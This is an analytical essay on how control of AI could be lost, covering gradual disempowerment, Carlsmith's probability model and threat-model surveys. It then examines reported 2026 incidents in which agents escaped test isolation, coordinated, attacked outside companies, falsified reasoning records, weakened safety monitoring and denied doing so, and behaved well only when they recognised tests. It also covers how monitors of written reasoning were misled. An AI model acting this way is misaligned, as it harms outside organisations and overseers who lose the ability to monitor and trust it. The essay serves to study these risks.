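Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that requires no power-seeking AI and no sudden advance. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions need people to function. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of America's GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because their work is useful.

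AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work. AI might do the complex work too. Workers would then lose their income and their power to strike, and consumers would lose much of their influence over what companies produce. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems would also produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people believe. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

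Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment would be likely to kill people, but either could be permanent.

This mechanism assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work and that politics fails to compensate them. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be an early but ambiguous sign, because that share could also fall in a society whose citizens owned the machines and still governed themselves. Strong economic growth would not be strong evidence against the mechanism, since people could lose relative power while the economy prospered. It would be better evidence if voters kept control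 of public spending and the rules for AI after their labour had lost much of its value.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh calls a sudden takeover "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event brings it down. The accumulative process has four stages: a disturbance occurs, spreads through connected systems, grows as those systems react to each other, and pushes the whole network past a threshold. For example, an automated trading error might set off other trading programs and spread from the markets to the wider economy.

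Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not replaced them. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories engineer pathogens with the help of AI, and governments watch everyone. None of these problems alone would end civilisation, but a society suffering from all of them might not survive another shock.

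Kasirzadeh's hypothesis assumes that damage accumulates faster than people can repair it, and that a collapse would be permanent. It would look more plausible if each cyberattack or financial crisis left institutions weaker than the last one did, and less plausible if they kept recovering fully. Permanence is harder to defend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an argument that a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely. This mechanism could also cause a civilisational catastrophe while people still controlled every AI system.

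In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the sociological theorist Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. He argues that their accounts contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People who feel threatened usually organise, and organised groups have often changed how societies use a technology. This is a good criticism, if slightly overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. A movement that succeeded in slowing or reversing the adoption of AI would be evidence against both accounts. Jedlička also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology exists.

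### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. On their book's website, they compare the problem to a game against the chess program Stockfish 17 (*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*). You can't predict its moves unless you play at least as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will win. If the comparison holds, critics such as Das are wrong to demand a detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen.

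The comparison with chess assumes a conflict, however. The rules of chess make one player's win the other's loss, but an AI system's success would be bad for people only if its goals conflicted with theirs, and the analogy gives no reason to think they would. The comparison also assumes that the AI would be stronger. We know that Stockfish is stronger than any human because it has played a great many games. No such record exists for AI against humanity, and that contest would involve armies, factories and courts as well as reasoning.

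Chess players also start with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what happens when the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. The chess program AlphaZero has an estimated rating of about 3,500, and a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points. If that scale holds for larger handicaps, starting without a rook, which players usually count as five pawns, would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 1,000 points, to around the 2,500 a human needs to become a grandmaster. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the world's weapons, factories and power stations, so greater intelligence alone doesn't settle the result. That advantage might not last if people handed these over to AI, as Christiano and Critch expect.

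A Lawfare review of the book reaches a similar conclusion, naming three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The chess argument shows that not knowing how an AI would win is a poor reason to feel safe, but it establishes more than that only for readers who already answer these questions as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

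Barnett and colleagues object that a theory that predicts no route is almost impossible to refute. If a friendly AI system may only be pretending, neither good nor bad behaviour can count against the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The suspicion is logically possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models behave in a friendly way, yet treat this as compatible with their theory.

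Defenders of such theories reply that their opponents' views are just as hard to refute. Someone who expects powerful AI agents to lead to disaster and someone who expects equally powerful agents to be harmless may make identical predictions until disaster either happens or doesn't. Those who feared disaster did risk being wrong when they predicted that AI would become powerful and act as an agent, since many people doubted both.

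This is a fair answer to the charge of being unfalsifiable, but it gives no further reason to expect disaster. It is also consistent with the adversarial collaboration, in which hardly any single event before 2030 would have changed either side's views much. The premises are easier to test than the final prediction. Researchers can study whether training produces the intended goals, whether AI systems hide what they do, and whether companies correct failures in time.

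### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used the power-seeking argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
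| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
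| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the updated report keeps the old figures for the six premises, so it doesn't show which ones changed.

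Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce such a revision. Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%, while six at 50% give 1.6%. Carlsmith's result is equivalent to six premises at about 61% each, and raising them all to 68% would nearly double it. Hardly anyone can tell a 61% chance from a 68% chance when the subject is AI in 2070. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood.

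The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling on a number. Someone could put the third premise at 80% and the fifth at 20% and still get 5.1%. That person would think alignment much harder than Carlsmith does but be more confident that society would contain the damage. Progress in AI affects only some of the premises. Someone who thinks that events up to 2026 have already confirmed the first two would get 9.9% without changing any other figure.

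Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the answer downwards, partly because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three later steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. The correct answer is (0.8³ + 0.2³) ÷ 2, or 26%, because if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps more likely.

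Another possible bias, mentioned by Kenton and colleagues, is that people seldom give any claim a probability near 100%, so every extra premise lowers the final probability, even when that premise is almost certainly true. As a check, Carlsmith recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The check is weak because Carlsmith chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version. Using fewer premises can also hide steps that need to happen.

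### More than one route

Carlsmith's multiplication gives the probability of one kind of scenario. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, and Christiano accepts that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". But a catastrophe happens if any of the scenarios occurs, so each additional one raises the total probability. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound even for power-seeking AI because, for instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that removing almost any factor on the list would still leave some risk.

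Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four mechanisms had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. It would be 20% if no two could happen together, and 5% if all four always happened together. The real mechanisms are probably not independent. A government strong enough to regulate AI firmly might block several at once, and a slow drift could leave society dependent on AI systems that later seize power.

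Some of the routes leave most people alive, which is another reason not to treat extinction as the whole risk. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in that time.

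The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration thought that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If so, the same arithmetic lowers the chance of survival. For example, if survival requires six successes, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive AI, any one of which would be enough. Progress might stall for technical reasons, humanity might ban dangerous research, powerful AI might have acceptable goals, or people might detect and disable systems with unacceptable ones. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines their model. If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

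Grossi shows that this figure is unstable, because the same professed ignorance can give answers that differ by a factor of more than 25. People may well rely on AI to oversee AI, and such oversight fails if the overseeing systems are misaligned too. Allowing for this raises the risk to 9.4%, and allowing for oversight methods that depend on a research ban raises it to 10.4%. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one with an even chance of working would cut the original figure to 3.1%, and adding four would cut it to 0.4%.

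The ways of surviving can also interfere with each other. If a ban stopped most safety research and somebody built powerful AI anyway, people would have to try to control it with outdated methods. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents cut investment and left countries running older, less safe reactors.

### Where safety researchers' stories agree

In 2022 Google DeepMind's AGI safety team compared ten published and unpublished accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team sorted the accounts by the technical fault that makes the AI misaligned and by how that misalignment leads to catastrophe. *Clarifying AI X-risk* summarises the results, and Kenton and colleagues give the details.

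It considered two faults. In specification gaming, the training process rewards the wrong behaviour, as when a system that earns rewards for compelling results learns to falsify data. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are correct but the system learns a different goal that happens to fit them, as did the agent that went to the coin's old position. Eight of the ten accounts end with a misaligned system seeking power, and five of those eight involve both faults. Only Critch's story and the first half of Christiano's describe a catastrophe caused by interactions among many systems.

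The team also agreed on its own scenario for how control would most likely be lost. In it, companies scale up existing kinds of models and train them with human feedback. A model learns to plan towards a goal nobody intended and hides this from its overseers, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs. DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than it seems from their arguments, although they still differ over how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it.

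That agreement has limits. The DeepMind team chose popular accounts in which the main source of risk is technical, so it left out catastrophes that result mainly from people's decisions about how to use AI. The 2021 survey, which offered war and misuse as options, found no such agreement. The DeepMind team also asked what would most likely cause a catastrophe if one happened, not how likely a catastrophe is. Carlsmith, who put the probability at 5%, and Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is the default, could therefore both accept much of the story.

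Even the accounts that end in power-seeking differ over speed and human conduct. Soares expects a system's abilities to leap ahead just as the methods for controlling it stop working. Ajeya Cotra's account doesn't require such a leap, but it assumes that companies race to build powerful AI and take only basic precautions. *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, a later guide to the same accounts, criticises the classification of technical causes as inadequate. Shah sets a higher standard in the slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, asking for an account of how people will build AGI combined with an account of how it leads to catastrophe. According to the slides, compelling examples do not yet exist.

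Since 2022, researchers have described more ways control could be lost. They once argued mainly about how a system might seize power, but now they also have to consider whether people might give it away. The DeepMind team had noted that the literature might have neglected interactions among many systems, and Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group have since described catastrophes that arise from whole economies and political systems. Grey and Segerie now treat "systemic" risks as one of three main categories, alongside misuse and misalignment, and Bengio and colleagues count passive dependence on AI as a form of losing control.

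A member of the DeepMind team later wrote that the consensus account of power-seeking AI held up, but was uncertain whether language models would develop goals strong enough to make them deceive their overseers. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues had noted little evidence of machine-learning systems seeking power on their own. Researchers have since run experiments on both questions.

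## Laboratory tests and incidents with deployed agents

By the end of 2026 researchers had many examples of AI models deceiving people, ignoring limits and breaking into computers nobody had asked them to attack. But theories of how control could be lost differ mainly about causes, and a record of what a model did often doesn't show why it did it. Controlled tests help because researchers can change one thing at a time, though a model may notice it is being tested.

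### Tests that a model can recognise

In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The company's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, attributed the drop to the model having become much better at recognising tests, rather than to better alignment. When Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, it chose the most ethical option.

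They checked this by altering Sonnet 4.5's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers found one associated with being tested, subtracted it and reran the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The model and the tests were the same in both conditions, so awareness of being tested probably explains much of the perfect score. The 8% figure is less certain. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because altering a network's activations can disturb its behaviour in unrelated ways. The experiment also doesn't show what the model was aiming at, if anything. A model with a hidden goal would behave well in tests, but so would one that had merely learned which answers score well in such scenarios.

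Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into ordinary text. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations suggested that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so.

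Two months later the opposite problem came to light. Models had attacked real computers while writing that they were in a simulation.

### The July disclosures

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could find and exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Much of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI staff could use.

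The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

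Faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the record of how they had reached their answers, so they researched how to falsify that record. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR thinks the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the rest, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others.

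The episode looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, since agents with many different tasks arrived at the same intermediate aim, although that aim was to pass a test. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In each, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational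 failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had arguably been reasonable to assume that what they found was part of the exercise.

In September, after further analysis, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now attributed the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

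### Rerunning the incidents

Anthropic changed its mind largely because of experiments. Its researchers restarted each model from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing what the model had seen, and compared what it did next.

| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Stronger signs of reality made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
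| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | It usually carried on attacking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Broke into that company and took data | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

A second comparison suggests that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the attack, the copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

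The results for Opus 4.7 fit a different explanation, that the instructions were at fault. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had suggested in July that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true of Opus 4.7, but it is harder to believe of Mythos 5, which also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the access was not a configuration error.

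Anthropic then built an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. The imitation was a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm assumed that misalignment would stay as bad as it was in July. A fall of this size would be a reason to doubt that assumption, if the improvement carried over to the real world.

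The 30% result may not carry over to deployed agents. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case. An experiment like this can't distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation and plays along, harming nobody, from a dangerous model that uses "simulation" as an excuse. The 30% could therefore overstate the danger, but it could also understate it if newer models behave better when they suspect a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

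Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. This reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but it didn't become more common as training went on. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the rewards directly encouraged it.

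### A longer list of incidents

More cases emerged over the following months. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to a report carried by ABC11. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had been editing a German coding wiki since mid-May, reportedly more than 15,000 times. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune article that month.

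Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The cases OpenAI described on 20 October caused less visible damage but bear more directly on loss of control. ABC News reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that an agent keeps working on its task after it should have stopped, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

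The growing list of incidents depends on where companies look and what they publish, so it doesn't establish a trend. Anthropic's July report covered six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Many of those 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

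OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki episode because it resembled cases the company had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. So the public record is probably incomplete, and nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

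### Three readings

Some experts saw the July attack as an early loss of control. Within days of the disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported their concern in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own internal red lines*. The agents had coordinated, concealed their methods and attacked an outside company without instructions to do so. But an event counts as loss of control only if there is no clear way to regain control, and the attack wound down once many of the agents' runs had ended. METR does not know why so many runs stopped at about the same time, so the way the attack ended is weak evidence that anybody was in control.

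OpenAI says the agents were simply trying too hard to complete the test. The AI company Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) similarly describes the attack as an unusually stark case of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. The impossible tasks and the obsession with the scorer fit this explanation. It is more doubtful that the behaviour was benign. An agent that weakens its own monitoring to get a job done is behaving as Hinton's argument about subgoals predicts, whether or not it wishes anyone harm. Trying too hard and early loss of control may therefore be the same behaviour at different levels of capability.

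The third explanation is bad engineering. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says the companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and unsolvable tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that better supervision could have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the system was not running at the time. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why they attacked it, especially since METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

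The companies now combine these explanations. OpenAI said in July that it needed to strengthen alignment, monitoring and security during tests, according to Scientific American. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic as saying at the end of August that operational security had failed and that there were also two alignment problems.

Further tests could still show how much each explanation contributes, because they lead us to expect different results.

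| What to examine | If this is early loss of control | If agents are over-persistent | If permissions and engineering are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after the task ends | Agents try to keep the access they gained | Agents stop | Agents stop |
| The same task with clear limits and a possible solution | Agents still cross the limits when that brings useful access | Agents cross them less, but still do so when the work is hard | Misbehaviour almost disappears |
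| Work unrelated to hacking | Agents seek access or avoid oversight there too | Agents cheat wherever success is difficult | Agents seldom misbehave |
| Activity inside the model | Plans that go beyond the task | Signs that the model registers the action as unwanted | An honest mistake about what it may do |

OpenAI's agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which suggested a more deeply rooted problem to Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motivations of AI agents. He told Shepparton News that it was like learning that a pupil cheats in every class, not only in computer class. This cheating and the reruns of Mythos 5 weaken the engineering explanation, while Opus 4.7's response to the clues about authorisation supports it. Nobody has reported an agent that kept pursuing its own aims after its task was over. Yudkowsky would answer that a capable system would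 hide such aims, but the agents of 2026 were bad enough at hiding things that the lack of such reports is at least some evidence that they had none.

The incidents make it hard to maintain that AI agents will deceive, coordinate or cross boundaries only when told to. Accounts of a sudden takeover and Christiano's account of many influence-seeking systems both depend on such behaviour, so both have become somewhat more plausible. The incidents don't favour one over the other, and they don't show that an agent's goals would conflict with human survival. They also provide almost no evidence about whether people will gradually lose influence as AI replaces their labour, because no test of a hacking agent could reveal that.

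### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The decision was probably expensive. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

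OpenAI had good reason to cancel the release whether the model deceived its testers because of a hidden goal, excessive persistence or a badly designed training environment. Someone who expects a rapid takeover and someone who worries only about fraud could both have supported the decision, which shows that people can sometimes agree on a response before they agree on a mechanism.

The cause of the fault matters again when the company tries to repair it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a successor passes the tests that its predecessor failed, the deception may be gone, or the new model may be better at recognising the tests. Cancelling a release also protects only the public, and doesn't make the model safe to use inside the company. The research model in the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, and Jain acknowledged that models have to be safe inside the company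 as well.

### Why a model's workings remain uncertain

Most of the evidence about why models misbehave comes from their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Written reasoning can also mislead readers. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents, those designed to look for sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

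Reading activations directly might avoid these problems. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making better progress at translating activations into text. It considers it urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because it worries that written reasoning will reveal less as models become more capable.

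Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because a single artificial neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers who accept this explanation train a second model to separate the concepts, so they study only an approximation of the original network.

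It is also hard to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, and warns that the data may not be enough to single out one explanation.

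Translating activations into text takes less work than a full explanation, but it doesn't avoid this problem. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a false description can be rewarded if it helps the second copy. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and they helped auditing agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. This is good evidence that the method finds real problems, though a particular sentence about what a model was "thinking" could still be wrong.

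Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples. The last layer of an old image model contained almost no interpretable neurons, but after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have much to work out before they could explain why an agent attacked a company.

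Simpler tools can sometimes detect misbehaviour without explaining it. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it. A detector like this could stop an agent in time, which may be all an operator needs, but it can't show whether the agent would seek power if it were more capable.

The theories of catastrophe disagree about this, and there is little evidence from inside the models involved in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote was sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. There is even less evidence about the main model in the Hugging Face attack. METR could not question it after the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

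## Trend measurements and scenario models used to set dates

What AI agents can do is easier to measure than why they do it, so most forecasts of dates start from a measure of capability. A forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as the milestone, and works out when the trend will reach that level. This gives a date for a capability, and turning it into a date for losing control requires several more assumptions, which few forecasters spell out.

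### Time horizons

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length.

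In a simple version of that curve, an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h ÷ 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and about a tenth if b is 0.6. A headline about "week-long tasks" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the success rate.

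The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run unsupervised. It is an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers start with little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

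When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and new testing software.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
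| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth since 2023 looks faster on the revised tasks mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The choice of starting year affects the measured growth rate even more. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on the revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold before. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of AI companies' computing power.

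That slowdown had not appeared by November. METR published its latest measurements on the 20th in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

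### From hours to months

The number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting point. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about 54 times as long, which is 5.75 doublings, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
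|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 7 months | September 2029 (40 months) | October 2031 (65 months) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 4 months | April 2028 (23 months) | June 2029 (37 months) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 3.6 months | January 2028 (21 months) | February 2029 (34 months) |
| About 40 hours, probably at 50% success, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 (7 months) | July 2028 (20 months) |

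Faisal does not say which success rate the working week refers to, but it is probably 50%. If it were 80%, the horizon would have grown from 3.1 to 40 hours in about six months. It would have doubled every seven or eight weeks, twice as fast as the trend METR reported.

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 moves a date by a little over four months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the date when the horizon reaches one working month by more than a year and a half.

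Past growth in AI time horizons may overstate the pace of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Trends that begin with GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, include this easier stretch.

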